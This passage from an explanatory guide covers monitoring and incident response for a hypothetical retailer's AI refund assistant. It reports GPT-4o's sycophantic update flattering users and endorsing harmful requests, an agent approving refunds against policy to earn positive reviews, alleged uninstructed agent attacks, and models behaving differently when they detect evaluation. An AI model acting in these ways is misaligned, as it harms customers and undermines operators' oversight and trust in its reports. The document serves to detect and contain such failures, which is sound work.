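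Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. It added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient calculation, and began building tools to investigate user reports without weakening privacy. Testing the live service matters most for the routing error, because a model can pass every test before release and still give bad answers when requests reach the wrong server.

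### A similar case in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026), this time about changes to a product rather than to its servers. It again describes three overlapping causes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, because long pauses made the program look frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much faster replies. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

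On 26 March engineers released a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug made the software keep deleting it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It arose only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took over a week to find the cause, and released the fix on 10 April. The bug also had an effect outside the model's replies. Deleting the reasoning stopped the software from reusing stored input, and users complained that their usage limits ran out too fast. A retailer that tracks its cost per conversation might spot a quality fault in the same way.

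The third cause resembles the shortened prompt behind the refund assistant's wrong deadline. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

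Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might trade quality for something else, it has added longer trial periods and gradual releases. More of its staff will also use the public version, because the internal version had behaved differently.

The two postmortems show that a provider with far more engineers than the retailer can need weeks to confirm a decline, even while its customers complain about it. Both come from one company describing its own products, so they can't establish how common such failures are.

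### Detection methods and their blind spots

An exact check of the dates on every refund would have caught the boots payment at once. The methods below are for free-text replies.

**Fixed test questions.** Every night, the retailer can ask the assistant the same 1,000 questions and score its replies against an agreed answer key. Because the questions don't change, a lower score suggests a change in the system rather than in what customers ask. Using the same questions also makes small declines easier to detect. Suppose the score falls from 950 to 930. If each score came from a separate random sample of questions, the difference would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance. But if the questions were the same, and 30 answers went from right to wrong while only 10 went from wrong to right, the probability of a split that uneven by chance is about 0.2%.

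The method works well for prompt edits and model updates. It does not cover furniture until someone writes questions about it. If the returns policy changes but the answer key does not, the test will mark the outdated reply as correct. The test can also miss a fault that affects a small share of traffic. With sticky routing, all 1,000 questions might go to a healthy server while some customers keep being sent to a faulty one. Rao and colleagues add that some models have been able to detect when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in tests.

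**Graded samples of live traffic.** Staff or a second model grade a random sample of each day's conversations. New subjects appear in the sample as soon as customers raise them. But the grader has to know the right answer. If the index still holds last year's returns policy and the grader checks replies against it, the grader will approve every reply that repeats the old policy. Small samples are also slow to reveal a modest decline.

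**Measures of the input.** Software can sort customers' messages by subject and compare the current mix with the baseline. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether loan applicants still resemble those in the data behind a credit score:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the share of messages on subject i in the baseline period, aᵢ is the share now, and the sum covers all subjects. Suppose the share of messages about returns falls from 40% to 35%, delivery falls from 40% to 30%, payments stay at 15%, and collection rises from 5% to 20%. The four terms are 0.007, 0.029, 0 and 0.208, which add up to a PSI of 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 mean little change and values above 0.25 mean a large change.

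The rule takes no account of sample size. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI averages about 0.18 with ten subjects and 100 messages in each period, but below 0.001 with all 20,000 daily messages. A high value may also reflect a harmless change, such as an increase in delivery questions before Christmas. The PSI does not rise after a bad prompt edit, because the customers' messages stay the same.

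Sorting by subject can miss a change within a subject. Many teams therefore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Panellists at a webinar covered in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) named drift in meaning and in embeddings among the problems of running AI agents. If the retailer switches embedding models, all the numbers change at once, so it has to recalculate the baseline.

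**Complaints and corrections.** Complaints gave Anthropic its first warning in both cases, and they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But they are biased. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A customer who wrongly receives $80 for old boots has no reason to write in, and one who hears "30 days" instead of 60 may believe it. If one in 100 of those misinformed customers complains, an error that affects 100 people a day produces one complaint a day.

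Complaints can also increase for no technical reason. In 2025 Willison remarked that complaints about declining models are often unfounded. Yet Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, acknowledged that real faults were behind two months of complaints about Claude Code. A retailer should therefore neither dismiss a rise in complaints nor treat it as proof of a fault. Staff can open the traces of 50 complaints and look for a shared subject, date or version. Corrections that customers make during a conversation, such as "no, I said the boots were faulty", are often more useful because they arrive immediately and show exactly which reply was wrong.

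**Later outcomes.** Disputed payments, parcels the warehouse refuses, and customers who contact the retailer again about the same order are evidence that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. This evidence arrives late, sometimes months after the reply. It is also incomplete, because a customer who believes the wrong deadline and keeps a broken kettle never appears in the returns data.

For the refund assistant, a sensible combination is an exact check on every payment, a fixed set of questions run every night and after every change, and a graded sample every day. Complaints and later outcomes help find failures that these checks miss.

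### How many graded answers a decline requires

Suppose the assistant normally answers 95% of questions correctly, and a change reduces this to 93%. The retailer grades a random sample from before the change and another from after it. Two choices determine how many answers it needs. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when none exists, commonly 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, commonly 80%. For two accuracy rates p₁ and p₂, the number of graded answers in each period is approximately:

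n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With 0.95 and 0.93, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 answers in each period. A team that grades 100 answers a day needs 22 days after the change to collect them. The two-point fall produces 400 extra wrong answers a day, or 8,800 over those 22 days.

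Larger declines show up much sooner. A fall from 95% to 85% takes about 140 answers in each period to detect, less than two days' work. Smaller declines take far more answers because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If a routing error like Anthropic's spoiled 0.8% of the assistant's replies, staff would need about 12,500 graded answers in each period, or four months of grading. Detecting the wrong refund deadline, which affects one reply in 200, would take about 31,000 answers and more than ten months.

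The retailer can shorten the wait in several ways. One is to build a long baseline. If staff know from months of grading that 95% is normal, they need to grade only about 1,000 new answers to detect a fall to 93%, which takes ten or eleven days. Another is to grade by subject. If 1,000 of the 20,000 daily questions concern faulty goods, the 100 wrong deadlines barely change the overall error rate, but they raise the rate for that subject by ten points, perhaps from 5% to 15%. A team that divides its 100 daily grades equally among ten subjects could detect this in 14 days instead of ten months.

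The retailer can also limit the damage while it measures. If it uses a new system prompt for only 10% of customers, a two-point fall causes 40 extra wrong answers a day instead of 400. Both groups ask questions in the same weeks, so the retailer won't mistake a seasonal change in the questions for an effect of the new prompt.

### When the grader makes mistakes

These figures assume that the grader is always right. Suppose instead that it catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 5% of good ones. If e is the true error rate, the measured rate is:

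0.80 × e + 0.05 × (1 − e) = 0.05 + 0.75 × e

At a true error rate of 5%, the grader flags 8.75% of answers as wrong, and more than half of those are correct. When the true rate rises to 7%, the grader flags 10.25%. The two-point rise in errors appears as only 1.5 points, and the false flags add noise, so the retailer now needs about 6,000 graded answers in each period to detect it. At 100 a day that takes 60 days, and the assistant gives 24,000 extra wrong answers in the meantime.

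Staff who know the grader's two error rates can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate, but this correction doesn't reduce the noise, so they also need to grade more answers. A model can grade thousands a day at a price human staff couldn't match, and 6,000 answers are only about seven hours of the assistant's traffic. A mediocre grader that scores every answer can therefore detect a decline better than an excellent one that scores 100 a day.

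This holds only while the grader's behaviour stays constant. If an update makes it flag 6.5% of good answers instead of 5%, the reported error rate rises by 1.4 points although the assistant hasn't changed. That rise looks almost exactly like the real decline. The retailer should keep the grading model on one version and regularly test it on a few hundred answers that experienced staff have already marked.

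An average catch rate of 80% can also hide a complete failure on one kind of error. A grader working without the 60-day rule for faulty goods will approve every wrong deadline, however many replies it checks. Using the same model to write and grade replies increases this risk, because the model is likely to make the same mistakes in both tasks. Human graders make mistakes too, so it helps to have two people mark some of the same answers separately and discuss any disagreements.

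### Alert thresholds and false alarms

A single test at 5% significance has one chance in 20 of raising a false alarm. If the retailer runs such a test every day on an assistant that hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Testing ten subjects separately each day produces a false alarm every other day on average. People who receive that many soon stop reading them. An analyst who repeats one comparison daily as results accumulate, and stops at the first significant difference, has the same problem, because every repeat is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result.

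The table shows the compromise for a daily threshold, assuming that staff grade 100 answers a day without mistakes and that the normal error rate is 5%.

| Raise an alert at this many errors in 100 | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after errors rise to 7% | Extra wrong answers during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16 days | 4 days | 1,500 |
| 10 | 35 days | 6 days | 2,500 |
| 11 | 87 days | 11 days | 4,400 |
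| 12 | 234 days | 21 days | 8,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 12 errors to 10 spares customers about 6,000 wrong answers each time quality really falls by two points, but adds roughly nine false alarms a year. If an employee can investigate an alarm in half a day, the lower threshold is clearly worth using for answers about refund deadlines. For complaints about an unfriendly tone, the retailer might reasonably choose 12.

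Ten errors in one day are weak evidence, so staff should respond to an alert by grading more answers before anyone announces a decline. They can immediately grade another 1,000 from the past few days' stored traces, instead of waiting ten days for the ordinary sample to reach that size.

A running total uses the evidence better than separate daily counts. The statistician E. S. Page published the method, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954 for use in factories. In this example, the software adds each day's errors to the total and subtracts 6, the midpoint between the normal five and the seven that would cause concern. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero:

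total today = max(0, total yesterday + errors today − 6)

Suppose six days bring 8, 7, 9, 6, 8 and 8 errors. No single day reaches the threshold of 10, but the running total of errors in excess of six a day is 2, 3, 6, 6, 8 and then 10. With an alarm at a total of 10, the method takes around nine days on average to detect a rise to 7%, and false alarms come several months apart.

All these calculations treat answers as independent. Real errors come in clusters, because one damaged document or faulty server can spoil many replies on the same day, and quality may also differ between weekdays and weekends, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows. The retailer can test its threshold on a few months of past grades before relying on it.

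### What practitioners could not yet monitor

The retailer's difficulties are common, according to the NIST monitoring report by Rao and colleagues. The researchers started with 23 papers and reached 87 by following references and workshop participants' suggestions, with a cut-off in June 2025. In April and May 2025, they held one workshop for US federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for a NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

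Participants didn't know how to set a baseline, or how far performance should depart from it before someone acts. One asked how to tell "when a model becomes stale". Good reference answers were scarce, and according to the papers, correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable. Long-term tracking took more logging and patience than many organisations could manage. Systems spread over many machines kept their logs in separate places, which made it hard to follow one request from start to finish. One participant complained that people who monitor AI systems ignore the uncertainty in their own measurements, which is the problem the sample-size formula addresses.

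The workshop remarks are opinions from notes, with no count of how many organisations had each problem, and the research ended before Anthropic published either postmortem. Still, the postmortems support several of the concerns, including noisy measurements, user reports that staff couldn't easily interpret, and limited access to conversations. Both the workshops and the papers covered infrastructure monitoring relatively little, although all three of the 2025 bugs arose in infrastructure.

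Participants also said it was often unclear what an organisation should do once its monitoring found an anomaly. At the retailer, an alert about ten errors in 100 answers does not show whether the ten customers lost money or only read an awkwardly worded sentence.

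## Deciding whether a harmful output or action is an incident, and how serious

After an alert or a complaint, someone at the retailer has to triage the event, deciding whether it is an incident and how urgently to respond. A security team would ask whether anyone broke in, data leaked or a service stopped. None of these happened with the wrong refund deadline, but customers are losing money.

### Harm without a fault

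A language model writes plausible text, which can be false. When the assistant gives the wrong deadline for returns, every component may be working as designed. Security reports are a poor fit for such an event because, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), they assume that a malicious actor exploits a weakness and that the system's operator is the victim. Here there is no attacker, and the operator saves money at its customers' expense.

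If the incident categories cover only breaches and outages, forty reports that an AI system gave the same wrong deadline could be filed under "other" with complaints about torn parcels, and nobody would count them together.

The retailer may still have to pay for the mistake. Okoone's *Generative AI customer service creates a control problem*, a consultancy's article, cites Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed them about bereavement fares. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent policies.

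### Seven types of harm

A short list of harm types gives triage staff somewhere to file these events.

| Type | What it covers | Example from the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Injury, illness or death | It tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use |
| Psychological | Distress, dependence, or encouragement of delusions | It tells a customer in despair over a debt that nothing can help |
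| Financial | Loss of money, or of a right worth money | It gives a 30-day deadline instead of 60 |
| Discriminatory | Worse treatment of people in a particular group | It refuses more valid claims from customers who write imperfect English |
| Privacy | Exposure of personal information | It shows one customer another's address |
| Dangerous assistance | Help for someone who may seriously hurt others | It explains how to turn goods on sale into a weapon |
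| Unauthorised action | An act that the operator did not permit | It pays refunds outside the policy |

Dangerous assistance and unauthorised action describe what the system did, whether or not anyone has been hurt yet. They belong on the list because the company may never see the result. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can observe a model helping with a weapon but not what the user does next. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

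The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates ten categories of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment and democracy, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). It also rates direct harm separately from indirect harm and from harm that raters can only infer. A power company would need the infrastructure category, but a retailer probably wouldn't.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes classifying incidents by cause from classifying them by harm. The retailer should record both in separate fields, because staff can usually identify the harm on the first day but may need weeks to find the cause. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because responders can rarely determine it during triage. The three improper $80 refunds described earlier had different causes but identical entries in the payment ledger,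 and staff could have filed all three under "financial" immediately.

A support bot at Cursor, which makes programming software, presented a software bug as company policy, according to Okoone. That is a financial harm if customers cancelled or lost paid access because of it, and otherwise little more than an annoyance. Some cases need several labels from the list. Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Those images caused psychological harm and violated privacy, so an incident form that allows only one label would lose information.

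Gomez and colleagues also examined a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Although people died, the researchers did not class it as an AI incident, because the AI was a possible source of warning and had not helped cause the attack. Triage staff therefore need to ask whether the system contributed to the harm before they choose a type. A company that ignores a warning still has a serious problem in its own procedures.

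### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trained the update. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up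 and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably strengthened the effect, because they can favour agreeable replies. The model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

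The new model's results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The small share of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance.

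Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched the model despite these impressions. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

Harm can appear in ordinary conversations, and user satisfaction scores are a poor guide to whether a reply caused it. In an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. A real patient might have given that reply a thumbs-up, as might a customer who received an undeserved refund.

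By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce it, and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It promised to emphasise long-term satisfaction, change its training methods and system prompts, and let more users test models before release. Willison found this account "relatively thin", but he compared the longer one of 2 May to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

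In its longer account, OpenAI set new rules for launches. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts can now block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial looks good. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It would run an early trial with volunteers for some releases.

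Neither account estimates how many people the update harmed. Counting them would be difficult because the problem had no clear beginning. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before April and argues that the update made this much worse. To measure the update's effect, an investigator would need to know the earlier rate and subtract it.

### When an agent acts without authority

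OpenAI's update produced harmful text, but an agent can also do harm through its actions. Some of these events are control incidents. The definition by NIST, NSA and CISA covers "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. A control incident can happen during development, testing or everyday use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

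A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Whether such an event counts as an AI incident depends on the definition used. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds that some definitions include harm that could have happened but didn't, while others exclude it.

Unlike a cybersecurity incident, a control incident need not affect any computer's security. An agent can cause one by contacting outsiders or paying out money without permission. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), California is suing OpenAI over an alleged attack by 700 of its agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If the agents attacked without instructions, the attack was both a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

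The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but said that deployers of such agents might also use it. Their definitions work fairly well for classifying improper refunds.

| What happened | Who directed it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds customers outside the policy, and nobody told it to | Nobody | Control incident, if the sums are significant |
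| The agent follows an instruction that an attacker hid in a message | An attacker | Cybersecurity incident |
| An employee types "300 days" into the returns policy, and the agent applies it | The operator, by mistake | Financial harm, but no control incident |
| The agent requests a $900 refund that nobody asked for, and the payment system rejects it | Nobody | Control near-miss |
| The agent misreads a date and pays $80 for old boots | Nobody | Probably an isolated error |

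A case like the one in the top row has reportedly occurred. Digital Today reports that Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which credits the story to CNBC, adds that the agent was pursuing positive reviews. Both accounts are second-hand, so the details are uncertain, but an agent that approved refunds for that reason would be breaching the operator's policy without being instructed to.

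The definition leaves room for disagreement about the words "uninstructed" and "significant". The agencies call an action uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An honest customer who asks for a refund that isn't due is neither, so the payment could count as uninstructed even though somebody requested it. One $80 error is hardly significant, but 500 of them would cost $40,000. The retailer can avoid an argument during an incident by setting a threshold in advance, perhaps $1,000 in improper payments with one apparent cause.

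An action's severity depends on more than the amount of money involved. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades agents' actions by whether anyone can undo them, whether they reach beyond the user's own data, and whether they give somebody new access. By those tests, changing the email address on a customer's account could be worse than an $80 refund, because whoever owns the new address may be able to take over the account.

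### Building a severity score

The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance tells organisations to establish severity scores but leaves a common scoring method to future work. Microsoft stresses that inaccurate medical information is more serious than inaccurate trivia, and that traditional security measures cannot fully show how much it matters who is affected. The retailer could start with the illustrative points below.

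| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| 1. Harm to each person | 1 for a loss under $100 or brief distress; 2 for $100 to $999 or distress lasting days; 3 for $1,000 to $9,999 or an injury that needs treatment; 4 for anything worse |
| 2. Number of people exposed | 0 for fewer than 10; 1 for 10 to 99; 2 for 100 to 999; 3 for 1,000 to 9,999; one more for each further tenfold increase |
| 3. Reversibility | 0 if the retailer can put everything right; 1 if only part; 2 if nothing |
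| 4. Vulnerability | 1 if many of those exposed are children, ill or in financial difficulty |
| 5. Continuation | 1 if the failure is still happening |
| 6. Speed of spread | 1 if the number of new cases is rising each day |

Totals of 1 or 2 are Level 1, and the assistant's team can deal with them in working hours. Totals of 3 or 4 are Level 2, which the incident lead on duty handles the same day. Totals of 5 or 6 are Level 3, and a senior manager and the legal team join within an hour. Anything higher is Level 4 and goes to an executive at any hour.

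In steps 1 and 2, each point represents roughly a tenfold increase, so adding the points works like multiplying the harm by the number of people. A thousand customers who lose $80 each score 1 + 3, and a hundred who lose $800 each score 2 + 2. Both groups lose $80,000 in total. Annoyance alone scores nothing and ends the calculation, because otherwise an irritating greeting sent to 20,000 people a day would look like a serious incident.

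Adding points can also understate severe harm to a few people. If the assistant tells one customer that a recalled heater is safe, the sum might be only 5 or 6, even though the customer could die in a fire. The retailer should therefore assign Level 4 to any credible risk of death or serious injury, and to any agent it can't stop, whatever the sum.

For the wrong deadline, a typical loss is the $80 price of a faulty product, which gives 1 point. The retailer can still write to the customers and accept their returns, so reversibility adds nothing. The customers are not especially vulnerable, which also adds nothing. The error is continuing, which adds 1 point, but new cases are steady at about 100 a day, so the rate adds no more. The total is 2 points plus those for the number of people exposed.

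### Estimating how many people are affected

Suppose staff discover the wrong deadline ten days after the prompt edit, when the assistant has handled 200,000 conversations. They read 1,000 randomly chosen logs and find five bad answers, or 0.5%. At that rate, 1,000 people would have received a bad answer, assuming each conversation was with a different customer.

With a count as small as five, another sample might easily have contained three or eight bad answers. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. At the lower limit, a sample of 1,000 would have a 2.5% chance of containing five or more bad answers, and at the upper limit, a 2.5% chance of containing five or fewer. Statistical software gives limits of 0.16% and 1.16%, so the number of people affected is roughly between 320 and 2,330.

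The usual textbook formula is easier to calculate by hand:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.005 and n = 1,000, the formula gives a range of 0.06% to 0.94%, or about 130 to 1,870 people. It assumes that sampling errors are symmetrical, which is a poor approximation for rare events, and here it would lead the retailer to understate the worst case by more than 400 people.

At 320 people, the incident scores 2 + 2 = 4 and is Level 2. At 2,330, it scores 2 + 3 = 5 and is Level 3, so the five bad answers could justify either response. A bigger sample may not settle which level applies. If staff read 10,000 logs and found 50 bad answers, the range would narrow to about 740 to 1,320 people, which still includes the boundary at 1,000. The retailer should use the higher level for now because, as Microsoft argues, unnecessary escalation does little harm compared with delay.

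The retailer keeps every trace, so it can also search for replies about faulty goods that mention 30 days. This could replace the estimate with a near-complete list of names. But a search finds only the errors that staff know how to describe, so they still need the random sample to catch the same mistake in different wording or a related mistake on another subject.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If reviewers miss one bad answer in five, the estimate and both limits should be about a quarter higher. If the 1,000 logs come from customers who complained, the calculation is invalid, because those customers are more likely to have received a bad answer. Even if a sample of n logs contains no bad answers, a common rule of thumb is that the true rate could be as high as 3/n, which is 0.3% here, or 600 people.

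These are also numbers of people exposed. Perhaps one in ten of them would have returned a faulty product between day 31 and day 60, and only they stand to lose money. Early in an incident the number exposed is more useful, because the retailer can still warn people before they miss the deadline.

### How published scales compare

At NIST's May workshop, Neil Thompson of MIT presented a five-level severity scale in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*. Financial losses are negligible below $10,000, minor up to $1 million, substantial up to $100 million, severe up to $100 billion and catastrophic above that. Between 1 and 99 deaths count as substantial. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this scale to survey 272 experts about risks to the world over five years.

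If everyone exposed to the wrong deadline lost $80, the total would be between about $26,000 and $186,000, which is "minor". If only one in ten did, it would be about $2,600 to $18,600, which is "negligible" or barely "minor". Both ranges fall within the bottom two levels of the scale, which was built for global risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets its lowest level higher still, giving a $20 million theft and a bad multi-car crash as examples. A company that borrowed either scale would place nearly all its incidents at the lowest levels, so the ratings wouldn't help it decide which to handle first.

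The EU's digital resilience rules for finance, known as DORA, use thresholds closer to a company's scale. Gomez and colleagues list more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration over 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and a financial impact above €100,000. The retailer isn't a financial firm, but it could also measure several things separately.

The US national scheme for cyber incidents scores each incident from 0 to 100 using a weighted average and assigns it a priority from "baseline" to "emergency", according to the Cyber Policy Portal. An average lets low scores in some categories offset a very high score in another, the same weakness that the direct route to Level 4 is meant to correct.

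Rating each type of harm separately has the opposite problem, because it can understate the severity of an incident that causes several types of harm. When Gomez and colleagues tried their own criteria on ten incidents, the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots each reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none, although regulators had treated both as severe. They also found that existing scales ignore how vulnerable the affected person is, even though a reply that encourages delusions is far more dangerous to someone with psychosis.

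Any scale still requires judgement. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and the retailer makes a similar, smaller judgement when it treats distress lasting days as equal to a loss of $100 to $999. The weights also matter as much as the sample. If a continuing failure were scored two points instead of one, the wrong deadline would be Level 3 at both ends of its range.

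Someone also has to decide whose harm to score. Most people who used the sycophantic version of ChatGPT were probably annoyed at most, but a few may have been in danger. An average over 500 million users would hide the risk to those few, so the group at greatest risk needs its own score.

### From expected error to incident

With 95% accuracy, the assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers on a normal day, and the retailer cannot open an incident for each one. A single wrong answer is an expected error if its harm is small and easy to correct, it resembles no other recent error, and the overall error rate is within its usual range. Staff should correct it for the customer and record its type without opening an incident.

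A single output is an incident if it could cause serious harm, as the advice about the heater could, or if it exposes another customer's data. Small errors together become an incident when they share a cause or their rate exceeds a preset limit. Gomez and colleagues found that AI reporting frameworks tend to assess events one at a time, which makes accumulating harm hard to see. DORA, by contrast, requires financial firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause.

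During triage the cause is usually unknown, so the retailer needs a practical criterion that doesn't depend on it, such as three reports of the same wrong rule within a week. If chance alone produces one such report every two weeks on average, the probability of three or more in a week is about 1.4%. A team that tracks 50 kinds of error, each occurring at that rate, would still see a cluster like this by chance about every other week, so a cluster should prompt a search of the traces before anyone declares an incident.

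Some harm is always present, so an alarm that responds to every case would never stop. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of severe mental distress, though this figure does not establish how much of the distress ChatGPT caused. The researchers propose adopting the approach banks use for fraud, which is to measure normal losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. This works only if the normal level of harm is acceptable. A retailer that had misinformed 100 customers a day since launch would see no rise, so it needs a fixed limit for each type of harm as well as an alarm for changes.

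Any employee should be able to report a possible incident, and the incident lead on duty should decide whether it is one. The lead doesn't have to be an AI expert but needs quick access to people who can judge the harm, such as a consumer lawyer for refund rights or a product safety specialist for the heater. The team that runs the assistant should supply evidence but shouldn't be able to close the case alone, since an incident reflects badly on its work. Lowering a severity level should require a second person's agreement and a written reason. The lead also needs authority to declare an incident before anyone can prove it with numbers. OpenAI's testers, for example, had only an impression to report, and good test results contradicted it.

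## Stopping the harm: containment and the response playbook

Once the incident lead has declared an incident, the retailer has to stop the harm, usually before anyone knows the cause. Any action that does this is called containment. Security staff can contain a stolen password mostly by themselves, but containing the refund assistant may require changing the system prompt or a payment limit, and they may lack both the knowledge and the authority to do that.

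### The team and the authority to stop the system

CoSAI adds machine-learning engineers, data scientists, lawyers, business managers and communications staff to the usual team of security analysts. At the retailer, the engineer who maintains the prompt and the index can tell the team what changed recently and reverse it. The product owner, who is responsible for the assistant, knows what customers lose if it stops. A lawyer works out what the retailer owes customers, and an experienced refund clerk can recognise a wrong decision that looks right to an engineer.

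The team also needs a named contact at the provider, because only the provider can check its servers or restore a withdrawn model version. A support form that takes two days to get a reply is too slow to help in the first hour of an incident.

CoSAI's sample table of responsibilities makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. Engineers carry out the decision, the legal team advises, and communications staff are notified. This is sensible in office hours, but on a Sunday night the assistant could keep paying bad refunds while staff wait for legal advice. The retailer should therefore let either the incident lead or the on-call engineer remove the refund tool or shut down the whole assistant without further approval, and tell the others afterwards. An unnecessary one-hour stop is a nuisance, but some payments and bad advice can't be undone. Restarting the assistant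 should require approval from both the lead and the product owner.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the US agencies' October guidance asks company leaders to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. That suits a laboratory testing a powerful new model, but a retailer that waited for an executive before switching off a refund tool would only prolong the incident. An executive could still reasonably approve the restart after a Level 4 incident.

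Some decisions are too urgent to wait for a person. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend writing a control policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, and using software to enforce it automatically. Suppose the assistant pays 500 refunds a day, averaging $80 each, and pays out about $4,000 in a busy hour. The payment system could suspend the assistant's account whenever refunds exceed $8,000 in an hour, and then call the engineer.

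For everything else, Saul (2026), who heads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to draw up a containment decision tree before an incident. It should cover, among other things, what the team can isolate without breaking the live service and the consequences of doing nothing.

### Ways to contain a failure

The times below are estimates for the refund assistant, and assume that engineers have built and tested each option beforehand.

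| Option | Time needed | Side effects | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an input pattern, such as a known hidden instruction | Minutes | Some honest messages match the pattern too | The whole assistant, including the same failure in other words |
| Tighten a guardrail, for example to reject refunds on orders over 30 days old | Minutes to an hour | Customers with faulty goods lose valid claims between days 31 and 60 | The whole assistant, including wrong advice |
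| Remove the refund tool's permission to pay | Minutes | Customers wait for staff to process refunds | All answers, including wrong ones about refunds |
| Require human approval for each refund | Minutes | At three minutes each, 500 refunds take 25 staff hours a day | The whole assistant, but refunds are slower |
| Roll back the prompt, index or model | Minutes for a prompt, perhaps an hour for an index, a day or more for a model | Old faults return, and an old index may contain an old returns policy | The whole assistant, with its earlier behaviour |
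| Fall back to a search page and a refund form | Minutes | Less help for customers and more calls to staff | Policy pages, order lookup and manual refunds |
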